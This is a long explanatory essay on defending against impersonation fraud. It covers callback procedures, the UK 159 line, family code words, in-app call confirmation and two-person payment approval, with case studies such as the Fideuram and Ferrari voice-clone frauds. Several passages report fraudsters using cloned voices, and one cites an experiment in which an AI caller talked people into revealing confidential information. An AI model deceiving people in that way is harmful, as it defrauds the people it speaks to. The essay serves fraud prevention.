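A callback has five steps:

1. Write down the caller's name, staff number and any reference number.
2. End the call.
3. Find the authority's number in a place the caller did not suggest, such as the back of a bank card.
4. Ring that number, from a different phone if possible.
5. Describe the call and ask whether the authority made it.

British police forces recommend versions of this. Police Scotland's *Police impersonation fraud* advises people to take the officer's name and shoulder number and ring 101, the non-emergency police number. They can then go back to the conversation or arrange for the police to call them. The National Crime Agency's *Contact us* gives a phone number staffed 24 hours a day and an online form that asks for the officer's name and staff number.

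The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Impersonators sometimes use the names of real employees, so confirming that Sergeant Jones works at an office does not show that Sergeant Jones made the call. It is more useful to confirm whether the call itself was real, which the National Crime Agency says its control centre can do.

A callback number must come from an independent source because whoever supplies it decides who answers, as the callbacks in the Arizona State University experiment showed. Criminals also send messages with no link, only an urgent problem and a number to call. Wyoming Enterprise Technology Services' *Callback Phishing* explains that this catches people off guard because they made the call themselves.

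A search engine can also lead to a criminal's number. In July 2026 the FBI warned that AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader were promoting a fake version of its complaints website. The FBI recommends typing the address directly and avoiding sponsored search results.

### How a callback can fail

Krebs on Security (2020) describes a man who rang his real bank and still lost the money. "Mitch", a pseudonym for a man who had worked in computer security, received a call about fraud on his account. His phone displayed the bank's phone number, the same one printed on his debit card. He logged in to his account and found unauthorised withdrawals, as the caller had said. He and the bank later concluded that criminals had probably copied his card and PIN and made the withdrawals themselves, which would explain how the caller knew about them.

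When a second call the next day seemed odd, Mitch kept the caller on hold, rang the bank from another phone and asked whether it was also talking to him on the other line. The employee found an active call with "Mitch" and said yes, but that call came from an accomplice posing as him. Mitch then read a one-time code to the caller on hold, and the criminals used it to send $9,800 from his account. The bank later recovered the money.

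Mitch needed to know whether the bank had called him, not whether the bank was on the phone with someone using his name. He would also have been safer ending the suspicious call first, because the caller could then not have asked him for the code.

The criminals had also added a false travel notice for Florida to his bank account. Once an impersonator has changed an account's records, an honest employee who relies on them may repeat the impersonator's story.

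On older landlines, the line stayed open if the target hung up but the caller did not, so a target who then dialled the bank was still connected to the fraudster. Jackson (2015), in *BT Tweaks UK Phone Call Clearing Procedure Again to Stop Fraudsters*, reports that the British phone company BT used to keep such lines open for two to three minutes. It cut this to 10 seconds in 2014 and to 2 seconds in 2015, and other companies made similar changes. Surrey Police and the National Crime Agency still advise people to wait five minutes before calling. That is probably longer than necessary on most lines, and using a different phone avoids both the risk and the wait.

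Calling back from a different phone also protects against malicious software on the first one. Security Affairs describes FakeCall, Android malware that redirects a victim's outgoing calls to the attacker. It has mainly targeted people in South Korea.

Call forwarding diverts the calls a victim receives. City National Bank's *Scam Alert* (2026) warns that criminals persuade people to forward their incoming calls and texts to the criminal's device. Somatirtha's *New Call-Forwarding Scam Drains Bank Accounts Without Internet Access* reports a warning from Indian officials that criminals use forwarding to intercept verification calls. Forwarding would not divert the woman's call to the police, but a bank that rang her registered number to check a payment could reach the criminal. So could an employee who rang a director's mobile to check an instruction.

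Sometimes an authority cannot easily confirm a genuine contact. Report Fraud, the UK's national fraud reporting service, says in its *Public Advisory* that its staff may call from unlisted numbers, so failing to find a number in a search is weak evidence that the call is fake. Report Fraud asks people to ring its official number and quote their case reference. A switchboard without a record of outgoing calls might not recognise a genuine one, so "we have no record of that" is good evidence of a fake only if the authority logs every call.

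Surrey Police officers can put their police radio on loudspeaker so that the control room can confirm who they are. This is faster than ringing 101, but the person under suspicion holds the radio, and an accomplice or an AI voice could answer it. Ringing 101 avoids this problem.

### One number for every bank

The UK has made the third step easier for bank customers. Anyone who receives a suspicious call about money can hang up, dial 159, choose their bank from a menu and speak to its fraud team. Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, technology firms and phone companies, launched the service in September 2021. The service covers 99.2% of UK current accounts, according to Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls*.

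MoneyWeek's *159* notes that callers pay for the call, that the service does not cover pension or investment firms, and that few people seem to know about it. A few phone companies had not connected to the service when it passed a million calls.

Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) reports more than 400,000 calls for the year, or about 1,100 a day, and a 29% rise in daily volume. Yet the earlier announcement reported more than 1,600 calls a day. The figures may differ because the new one covers calls "connected" and the old one calls "made". The long-term trend is unclear until Stop Scams UK explains the difference.

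The group also says the service would have saved £4.5 million if 1% of the calls had each prevented a loss of £1,000, but the 1% and the £1,000 are both assumptions. To estimate the savings properly, the banks would have to record how many callers had received a fake call and were about to pay.

Losses to impersonators have fallen sharply since 159 began. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending money themselves.

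| Who the criminal posed as | Cases, 2021 | Cases, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank staff | 29,406 | 6,016 | −80% |
| Other organisations, including government departments | 26,227 | 18,435 | −30% |
| Chief executive or other senior manager | 461 | 197 | −57% |
| All authorised push payment fraud, including scams without impersonation | 195,996 | 248,070 | +27% |

The steepest fall was in the type of fraud that 159 addresses, but the service probably explains only part of it. Fraud by supposed senior managers also fell by more than half, although 159 does little for an employee who gets an email from a fake director. 2021 was also an unusually bad year for police and bank impersonation, and the fall measured from 2020 is 72%. UK Finance thinks the likely cause is advertising and the warnings that customers see while making a payment, which have taught them how banks behave.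 If so, the figures are encouraging evidence for procedural cues, but there is no comparison group to separate the effect of the warnings from that of 159 or the banks' own fraud controls.

Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million to £55.5 million. The number of cases fell by a larger proportion, so the average loss per case roughly doubled, to about £9,200.

### Code words and family questions

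A callback is less practical when a relative seems to be calling from a borrowed phone. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises families to agree on a secret word. Another option is to ask a question that only the real person could answer. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* recommends asking for exact details of a shared memory and never prompting the caller with personal information.

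The two methods differ in how much an impersonator can find out beforehand. Many family facts are online or in public records, and an AI caller with access to a search engine could look them up during the conversation. When the supposed bank employee asked Mitch for his address, he tried such a test by telling her to read it to him. She gave the address of his childhood home, but he assumed that she was new or bad at her job and did not recognize the deception.

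A question can stop a less prepared caller. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. One woman had received a call from a supposed grandson who would not give his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A caller who guessed would have had a one in three chance of naming a real grandson, and a better chance after looking at the family's social media. If the family had picked a code word at random from a list of 2,000, a single guess would have had a one in 2,000 chance of being right.

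A code word is still much weaker than a cryptographic key. The caller has to say it aloud, so anyone who hears it can reuse it, whereas each answer in a challenge-and-response system works only once. Families should therefore change the word after each use. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* cautions that criminals may discover a safe word. The person who receives the call should never say it first, and no official needs it. Starling Bank, which promotes the idea in the UK through its *Safe Phrases* campaign, promises never to ask customers for theirs.

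The official advice rests on little testing. The FBI cites no trial of code words. Starling says that its customers have not reported AI voice cloning, so their experience cannot show whether a safe phrase stops it. The bank's survey found that 28% of people in the UK believed they had been targets of a cloning scam in the past year, but respondents had no reliable way to know. LaRubbio and colleagues spoke to residents of one retirement community, many of whom had already agreed on code words and considered them strong protection. The researchers did not test whether residents would ask for the word during a convincing call. The study that cloned the voices of relatives and friends did not test code words either.

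A useful trial of code words would also count false alarms, because a frightened relative may forget the word. A caller who cannot give it could be an impostor or the real relative, so it is sensible to ring the relative's usual number before sending money.

LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people will ask for the code word only if they already suspect the call. A family could avoid this by asking for it whenever anyone requests money by phone, however convincing the voice. The woman in the police call can't use a code word, since she has never met the officer.

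### Confirmation in an app or under one official name

Monzo, a British bank, lets customers use its app, which they already trust for other purposes, to check whether one of its staff is calling them. The customer opens the app herself, and it displays what the bank's system has recorded. An impersonator can copy the bank's number and an employee's voice, but he would have to break into the app or the bank to change that display.

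A safe message in the app would say that the bank started the call and give the number it rang. An app that told Mitch only that the bank was on a call with him would have misled him as the employee did, because his impersonator really was on the phone to the bank. If the bank records these details for every outgoing call, the message "we are not calling you" is strong evidence of a fake, just as a failed authentication is informative when enrolment is complete.

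Governments can do something similar for text messages. Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies have generally sent their texts under a single name, gov.sg, so people have only one name to remember. This works only if phone companies stop everyone else from using that name, which requires a register of protected names.

Australia has made such registration mandatory. ISPreview puts the cost to the industry at less than 1% of annual revenue, and reports that Ofcom, the UK regulator, has recognised that a mandatory register could be effective. Ofcom instead proposed that messaging companies maintain their own policies on protected names, as part of a wider set of checks. It published its final rules in *Combatting mobile messaging scams* in July 2026.

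A sender name protects texts but not calls, so an impersonator can phone instead. *BVI* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying callers' claims, argues that people are less protected on a voice call than with a text from the same organisation, even though a caller can improvise.

### Branded calls and what their pilots measured

Branded calling is the nearest equivalent for voice calls. The recipient's screen shows a verified name, and sometimes a logo or a tick, while the phone rings. *BVI* notes that this protection ends when the recipient answers, because the branding doesn't verify what happens during the conversation.

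The best-known result from a public agency comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Huth's *How to Fix the Government's Phone Trust Gap* reports that the department needed an average of 10 attempts to reach a veteran before it began to authenticate its calls, and 2 afterwards. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the answer rate would have risen from 10% to 50%.

Huth is an executive at TransUnion, which sells this kind of service. He does not give the dates, the number of veterans or any other changes in how the department called them, and he cites no data published by the department, so the figure should count as a vendor's claim. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that more veterans answered and does not measure whether fewer lost money to impersonators. Higher answer rates help an agency arrange benefits or medical care, but they could also help a criminal who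 obtained a trusted brand.

Huth wants agencies to teach people to look for verified signals instead of telling them not to answer. He reports that in one week, more than 99% of calls purportedly from government agencies were unauthenticated. He does not say how many of those calls were genuine, but if many were, people who followed this advice would reject a lot of real officials.

*When Consumers Stop Answering, Everyone Loses*, published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, makes a similar case for an international system called Open Verifiable Calling. The GSMA argues that when people ignore unknown numbers, hospitals cannot confirm operations and banks cannot deliver fraud alerts. It announced a demonstration for a 2026 trade show but gave no measurements of answer rates or fraud.

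The GSMA also took part in a trial with Telefónica Tech, part of the Spanish phone company, in late 2025 and early 2026. It addressed the reverse problem, in which a criminal rings a company and poses as one of its customers. When a customer called, a message appeared in an app on her phone and she tapped to confirm. Dock Labs' *The Results of Telefónica's Caller Authentication Experiment* (2026) reports that this took less than 60 seconds on average, that 80% of participants found it faster than their usual experience, and that all preferred it to existing methods. Dock Labs supplied the technology. It calls the group of participants "limited" without giving a number, and reports no measure of fraud.

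Such a system might have stopped the accomplice who posed as Mitch to his bank, but only if Mitch had refused to confirm. He read out a one-time code because he thought he was talking to the bank, and he might have tapped a confirmation button for the same reason. A message such as "Someone is calling us as you and wants to send $9,800" would have given him a better chance to notice the fraud.

### Two people and limits on one call

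Companies can design their procedures so that one deceived employee cannot complete a payment. Insurance Business' *Phone scams cause 28% of APP fraud losses* recommends callbacks to independently verified numbers and two-person approval for payments above a set amount. It adds that an insurer may refuse a claim if the policy required reasonable precautions and the company had no such procedure.

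A second approver helps only if he checks the request himself. Suppose a caller can deceive one employee in three, the rate in the ViKing experiment under the strongest warning. If two employees decide independently, the caller deceives both about 11% of the time. If the second approves the request without checking it, as the tax agency managers did, the rate stays at 33%.

The second person must also get the information from outside the original call. Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* how a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He had suspected phishing, but dropped his doubts during a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues. All of them were fake, so their agreement did not verify the request.

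*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations should treat whatever people see or hear as potentially fake until someone verifies it. Under this stricter rule, a single call could start a sensitive request but never complete it. The table shows one way to apply the rule.

| Request by phone | What the call alone can do | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Block a card | Block it immediately | Verify the customer before unblocking it |
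| Pay a new recipient | Open a request | Ring the requester on a number already on file, and get a second approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Open a request | Ring the supplier on the number held before the request |
| Reset a password | Open a request | Verify the employee through a separate company system |
| Give customer data to the police | Open a request | Confirm it through the force's published contact details |

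A card can be blocked at once because a mistaken block is easy to reverse. The last row matters because criminals also send companies fake police requests for data.

Prevention matters more for companies because they recover less of the money. According to UK Finance, victims got back 20% of their losses to fake chief executives in 2025, compared with 80% for fake police and bank staff. The average fraud by a fake chief executive cost just over £28,000.

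### Delay, emergencies and people without smartphones

All these checks take time, and impersonators try to make any delay seem dangerous. Arshad describes a Californian mother who heard what sounded like her daughter crying, followed by a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her. He ordered the mother not to speak, so she could not ask for a code word. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. The deception ended when she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day.

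In a case like this, calling from another phone, or messaging someone else to ask them to call, takes very little effort compared with the possible loss. The call can fail because relatives do not always answer, as some participants told LaRubbio and colleagues. Families can reduce that risk by agreeing on several people to contact. If someone may be in immediate danger, the target should ring the emergency services instead of waiting five minutes for a line to clear.

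Institutions also need a procedure for genuine emergencies, or staff will invent exceptions under pressure. For example, a company can keep a second approver on duty at night so that urgent payments can be approved in minutes rather than the next morning. Letting senior managers skip the check would defeat its purpose, because they are the people an impersonator would choose to imitate.

Refusing to answer unknown numbers avoids the delay of verifying the caller, but some of the older people in the focus groups had missed time-sensitive medical messages this way.

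Checks that depend on an app exclude people who have no smartphone or cannot use the app. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about a related problem, proving their identity to government services. Selfies, photographs of documents and inaccessible websites often forced them to rely on someone else, who might then see their private information. An app that confirms calls would not need a selfie, but it would still have to work with a screen reader.

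Oommen and Sharma also describe what happened when the Social Security Administration announced in early 2025 that it would stop verifying people by phone for many services and require those who could not verify themselves online to visit an office. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have had to travel over 45 miles to the nearest one. After protests, the agency dropped the requirement for disability benefit and Medicare applications. An authority that adds confirmation through an app can avoid the same problem by also keeping a phone line where staff can look up the authority's outgoing calls.

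## What reported incidents show about which checks worked

People targeted by real frauds have money, accounts or data to lose, which the telephone experiments could not reproduce. Some incident reports also record what exposed the impersonator. But reported incidents are not a representative sample of impersonation, and the reports seldom prove that a voice was AI-generated. The last of the five cases in the table involves no AI voice, but it shows how impersonators deceive an institution that has a checking procedure.

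| Claimed identity | Channel | Request | What exposed it | Basis for saying that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials, including Marco Rubio (2023–2025) | Texts, voice messages, messaging apps | Login codes, documents, money, introductions | Unclear | Statements by the FBI and State Department officials |
| An officer of a Florida sheriff's office (October 2026) | Voicemail | Payment over a supposed arrest warrant | Unclear | The sheriff's statement |
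| A banking group's chief executive and a lawyer (February 2026) | WhatsApp, phone call, email | Transfers of €95 million | Internal controls, after the money had left | Press accounts of a criminal investigation |
| Ferrari's chief executive (July 2024) | WhatsApp, phone call | Help with a secret deal | A question about a book | Press account of what the target heard |
| Police officers (since at least 2021) | Email | Customer data from technology companies | Often nothing until later | No AI voice reported |

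### Messages from false senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April, impersonators had been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials or people they knew. Each account the impersonators broke into could give them the contact details of more people who trusted its owner.

The FBI described the requests in more detail in December 2025. After a brief exchange on a subject the target knew well, the impersonator almost immediately proposed moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. Once there, the impersonator might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president, or say that a company was considering the target for its board. Some impersonators then asked for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer abroad or an introduction to an associate. Others asked for an authentication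 code that would sync the impersonator's device with the target's contact list.

The request for a code is the clearest deviation, because nobody needs one to arrange a meeting. The FBI advises people never to give such a code to anyone by email, text or encrypted app, and a target can follow this advice without deciding whether the senator is real. The move to Signal is much weaker evidence of impersonation, because senior US officials use the app themselves, as a leaked group chat about air strikes in Yemen showed in March 2025.

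Both alerts use "vishing" narrowly, to mean malicious voice memos rather than live calls. The target can't question a voice memo, but is under less pressure than on a live call and can replay the message, wait an hour and call the official's office.

An impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor by text, Signal and voicemail, according to *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025). An official told Lee that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated", but Lee does not explain what exposed them. People of this rank also have staff who can ring the State Department, so we can learn little from these failures about what an ordinary target would notice.

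Lee also recounts a Wall Street Journal report about messages sent in the name of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The sender seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, and some people who received calls heard a voice like hers. The calls and messages did not come from her number, so anyone who had it saved could have noticed the difference, but an unfamiliar number can also mean that someone has changed phones. In that situation, the FBI advises verifying the new number through a platform the target has already confirmed.

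Scott Gee of the American Hospital Association recommends calling the official's office on a number found independently. He reasons that someone there will know if the official is really trying to make contact. This is a sensible check when the official is hard to reach in person. It could produce a false alarm if the official wrote privately without telling staff, and staff are least likely to know about a private approach on Signal.

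The FBI also tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, though it concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The listening experiments give little reason to rely on careful listening. Someone who listens closely and hears nothing wrong may become more confident that a fake voice is real.

The FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports between December 2023 and February 2025 about people posing as staff of its own Internet Crime Complaint Center. In almost all of the reports, the impersonator claimed to have recovered money that the victim had lost in an earlier fraud, or offered to help recover it, so fraud victims also need to verify the identity of anyone who claims to be investigating their case.

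### A cloned officer in a warrant scam

In October 2026 the sheriff of Osceola County, Florida, said that scammers had cloned an officer's voice and used his picture. They left a resident a voicemail, according to *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026), which relays a report by the television station News 6.

Cole identifies the officer as Sheriff Steve Moser, but the sheriff quoted in the same article is Chris Blackmon. The News 6 story concerned a sheriff's captain, and *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) describes a real deputy. The scammers therefore probably cloned the voice of a captain whom the headline misidentified as the sheriff.

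As in the invented police call, the visible breach of procedure was a demand for money over the phone to settle a warrant. Cole does not report whether the resident paid or how the sheriff's office learned of the voicemail, so we cannot tell from this case which check worked.

Cloning adds little when the target has never heard the officer, but here it may have helped the scammers deceive residents who looked the captain up. A suspicious resident could have found his photograph, and perhaps a video of him speaking, and both would have matched. The FBI's first recommendation is to research the caller, but in a case like this that is safe only if the resident ends by calling the sheriff's office.

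The warrant scam does not depend on voice cloning. In July, a Florida woman lost $34,000 to people posing as law enforcement. Herbet (2026), in *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say*, calls it a resurfaced scam about warrants, jury duty and court matters. In October, police arrested a Georgia woman over a $15,000 fraud in which callers claimed to be from the Volusia County sheriff's office. Lindsay (2026), in *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam*, reports that the office linked the scheme to inmates of Georgia prisons.

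### Ninety-five million euros and three false contacts

In February 2026, fraudsters persuaded Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, to send about €95 million ($108 million) abroad. Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud in September. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) gives the same amount, citing two people familiar with the matter.

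Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells Corriere's reconstruction:

1. Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and said that technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly.
2. Someone then rang him claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, who runs the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice.
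3. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm listed the companies and accounts to pay.
4. Molesini asked the bank's finance director to make the transfers, most of which went to China and Hong Kong.

It was unusual for the head of a large banking group to ask for money by WhatsApp, to be in a hurry, and to want a subsidiary to pay companies abroad on the group's behalf. The message gave an innocent reason for the oddest of these, much as the nurses in Hofling's experiment came up with one themselves when they noticed the overdose. The amount was not a warning sign, because Il Post considers it normal for this kind of deal and the bank manages about €450 billion.

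The same fraudsters controlled all three of the apparent confirmations Molesini received. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the real Nastasi knew nothing about the deal. A call to Messina on a number the bank already had would probably have ended the fraud. The finance director was a second person in the chain, but he carried out the chairman's instruction, and neither newspaper reports that he contacted Messina or the law firm himself. An Arup worker in Hong Kong had been in a similar position, since everyone who reassured him on the video call was fake.

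Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had gone. The bank then alerted other banks, and one in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Prosecutors in Milan, working with colleagues in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank. About €36 million, which the criminals had already converted into cryptocurrency, is still missing.

On those figures the bank recovered 62% of the money, so the widely quoted $108 million is the amount transferred out and the loss is closer to $41 million. The exact loss is uncertain: if it was €36 million, the Chinese bank must have returned about €46 million, but La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* puts the loss at €39.5 million. It dates the fraud to 23–25 February.

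Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and prosecutors are not investigating him. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that they are investigating one suspect and have opened inquiries into two more bank frauds that used cloned voices. In one, a manager reportedly authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026. In the other, a smaller bank sent about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money. Investigators have so far found no link between the three cases.

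il Giornale sees the cloned voice as a leap beyond earlier frauds against Italian companies, such as the €18 million that Maire Tecnimont lost. The clone probably did matter here, because Molesini knew the man it imitated. But the fraud began with a text message in the name of Messina, which required no cloning.

### Frauds that a call or a question stopped

Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, received a similar request for a million euros by email in the name of Giovanni Tria, then the economy minister. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Rai's chief executive, Fabrizio Salini, reread the email before any money was sent and found something unconvincing. He rang Tria, who knew nothing about it, and Rai did not pay. Investigators later found that several companies had paid into the same Hong Kong account.

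This fraud relied on email, so it doesn't show how well Salini would have judged a cloned voice. But Rai and Fideuram faced similar requests for urgent payments abroad in the name of someone important, and the visible difference between the two cases is that telephone call.

A Ferrari executive exposed an impersonator during a phone call by asking a personal question. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the executive had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive, but not from Vigna's usual number. In the call that followed, a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent said the matter was too sensitive for his normal phone and asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few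 days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The question was a good check because the answer came from a recent private conversation, so the caller could not have found it online. The executive also asked it before doing anything the caller wanted. The faults in the voice helped him only by making him suspicious, and he might not have noticed any if the caller had used better software.

In an older case, from 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to criminals because he believed he was talking to the chief executive of its parent company. *Deepfake of CEO's voice used to steal thousands in U.K. cybercrime* (Holmes, 2019) reports that he recognised the chief executive's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. The criminals then asked for a second and a third transfer. The repeated requests made him suspicious and he did not complete them, but this deviation came too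 late to stop the first payment, which had already moved through Hungary to Mexico.

Reports of a fraud that used the name of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, are useful because they include people who did not pay. The callers asked wealthy business people to fund ransoms for journalists supposedly held in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports that three targets filed complaints and that only the oil businessman Massimo Moratti had paid, handing over about €1 million. Prosecutors later recovered almost all of it. Coinlive's *Sophisticated Scam Targets Prominent Italians Using AI Voice Technology* adds that the callers also faked phone numbers and that many of the targets recognised the fraud.

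Most of the people asked refused to pay, possibly because it is very strange for a minister to ask private citizens for ransom money. Neither report describes what each person noticed, so the refusals could equally have resulted from callbacks, advice from staff or reluctance to pay a million euros.

Signed caller ID would have helped little in most of these cases, because WhatsApp, Signal and email traffic does not pass through the telephone companies that sign numbers. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages and calls so that outsiders cannot read or hear them, but encryption does not stop an impersonator from opening an account with a new number and using someone else's name and photograph.

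### Forged police requests to technology companies

Impersonators also pose as police to get information from companies. Officers normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain a customer's data, but in an emergency data request they ask for it without one. US law allows a company to disclose the data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that there is no time to wait.

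Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021 in response to forged requests of this kind. Krebs on Security explained the same month that criminals usually break into a police email account and send the request from it.

Checking the sender's email domain stops someone who writes from a lookalike address, but not someone who has hijacked a real police account. Email from a hijacked account leaves the police force's own mail server and carries any digital signature that the server adds, so the check correctly identifies the organisation whose system sent it but cannot show who was using the account. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and a criminal needs a working password from only one of them.

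Urgent requests lack evidence that a reviewer would otherwise check. A warrant names a court and a judge, so the company can call the court, but an emergency request may not have a case number yet. Refusing a genuine request could also contribute to a death within hours, while the company may never learn that it granted a false one, so a careful employee can easily conclude that it is safer to comply.

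In November 2024 the FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check whether the laws cited fit the country the request came from. A foreign police force has no reason to copy wording from the US code. Criminals can easily correct these deviations from procedure.

Some companies require officers to enrol in a portal before they can make requests. The company can then check whether someone really works for the force, and require a second proof of identity at each login. Most of the slow checking is therefore done before an emergency arises. A portal also keeps a history of requests, so a reviewer can notice when an officer who has never made one suddenly sends a dozen.

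How well a portal protects against impersonation depends on how it enrols users. If it emails a login link to any police address, someone who has hijacked a police email account can still get in. Google confirmed in September 2025 that someone had created a fraudulent account in its portal for law enforcement, though it said that nobody had used the account to make requests or obtain data. A company can also call back on the force's published number, which takes a few minutes and leaves the decision to someone who can find the officer.

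### Who was doing the talking

These incidents mostly show people using synthetic audio in frauds that they ran themselves. The FBI described voice memos, and the Osceola scammers left a voicemail, neither of which requires an AI system that can converse. The false Nastasi, however, spoke to Molesini by phone. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a person spoke through voice-changing software or an AI caller composed the replies.

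Headlines can confuse recorded messages with chatbots. The Daily Star reported the FBI's May 2025 alert as a story about "AI-voice chatbots", but the alert describes recorded messages and doesn't mention chatbots.

Some investment scams in Italy are closer to full automation. OECD's *AI-Powered Chatbots Used in Sophisticated Investment Scams on Messaging Apps in Italy* (2026) describes chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram that build trust with victims and manage thousands of conversations at once. Codacons, an Italian consumer association, warned of the scams. The chatbots used text, not voice, and the summary does not describe them as posing as officials.

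The ViKing experiment showed in 2024 that an AI caller could talk people into giving away confidential information, so criminals could be using AI callers without anyone having documented it. Investigators have no audio to examine unless somebody recorded the call.

### How anyone knows that a voice was AI

Victims usually conclude that a voice was AI because it sounded like someone who turned out not to have made the call. That shows the imitation was good, but a human mimic could also produce a German accent and a familiar melody. Some victims may have mistaken an ordinary human caller for an AI, as many participants in the study by Heiding and colleagues apparently did.

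Better evidence would include a recording that an examiner had compared with the real person's speech, records from a voice-cloning service, software on a seized computer or a suspect's confession. The accounts of the five cases contain none of these. The FBI may well have such evidence and be withholding it to protect an investigation. The Osceola voicemail could also be tested, although phone audio makes automatic detectors less reliable.

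Reporters differ in how firmly they say the fraudsters used AI. ANSA wrote that they had "allegedly" used an AI version of Crosetto's voice. Il Post cited Corriere for the claim that Nastasi's voice was cloned, and reported it in the conditional, which Italian journalists use for claims they have not confirmed. English-language headlines about the same fraud presented the use of AI as fact.

Police warnings are often too vague to classify. According to 9NEWS's *Voice spoofing scam alert* (2026), the Douglas County Sheriff's Office in Colorado warned of "voice spoofing" with audio taken from voicemails. That could mean cloning an officer's voice from a voicemail greeting or playing parts of the recording. Snowden reports in *Lincoln County sheriff warns of increase in impersonation scams* that the Lincoln County Sheriff's Office warned of a fast-growing "AI voice scam" in which callers pose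 as police. That could mean a clone of a particular officer's voice, a stock voice reading a script or an AI caller. Cole notes that recent warnings in Georgia and Pennsylvania do not mention cloning explicitly but say that the scammers sometimes sound like local officers, which could also be true of callers who don't use cloning, especially if the person they call has never met a local officer.

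### Reports that are missing and reports that repeat

*Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reports that when the FBI published its alert in May 2025, it did not immediately answer Reuters' question about how many people had received the messages. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the approach succeeded. The start date is also uncertain, because the FBI dated the campaign to April 2025 in its May alert but traced the activity back to 2023 in December. Either the impersonators had worked for well over a year before anyone connected the incidents, or the December alert covers a wider set of them.

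Successful frauds may stay secret because victims are embarrassed or have a reputation to protect. The Fideuram fraud took seven months to reach the newspapers, even though it involved tens of millions of euros and a criminal complaint. Some victims never discover the fraud, particularly if they gave away information instead of money. Failed attempts also go unrecorded because people who hang up on a false police officer usually don't report the call.

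Uneven reporting can make a good check look bad. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people receive a fraudulent call and half of them ring the authority back. Half of those who lose money report the call, but only 2% of those who lose nothing do.

| Invented example | Rang back | Did not ring back |
|---|---|---|
| People called | 500 | 500 |
| People who lost money | 10 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| Losses reported | 5 | 50 |
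| Failed attempts reported | about 10 | 8 |
| Losses as a share of reports | 34% | 86% |

In this example, callbacks cut the risk of loss by a factor of ten. Someone who had only the reports would see callbacks fail in a third of cases and conclude that they are far less useful than they are. If companies preferred to publicise the frauds they stopped and hide the ones they paid for, the reports would instead make callbacks look more useful than they are. Such a preference may partly explain why the Ferrari story is so well known, since it flatters the executive and the company lost nothing.

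Counting press articles also overstates the number of incidents, because many articles can cover the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its *FBI Warns of AI Voice Impersonation Scams Targeting U.S. Officials* lists more than 30 articles about a single alert, which the FBI issued in May 2025.

The monitor sorts events into "incidents", in which AI has already caused harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. It labelled most of the articles about the alert as incidents. But two articles with the same headline received different labels because, according to the monitor's explanations, the FBI's warning implied actual harm in one case and no harm was described in the other. Either label is defensible, because the alert doesn't name a victim or give the number of compromised accounts. Someone who filtered the database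 by label would therefore get a different history of the campaign depending on the label they chose.

Details also change as one outlet repeats another. Cole calls a captain a sheriff, and Il Post describes the victim of the 2024 video call in Hong Kong as a major financial institution, although it was Arup, an engineering firm. Such errors matter when someone uses the reports to work out which kinds of organisation criminals choose or whether the target knew the voice, though they do not change the account of what the fraudsters did.
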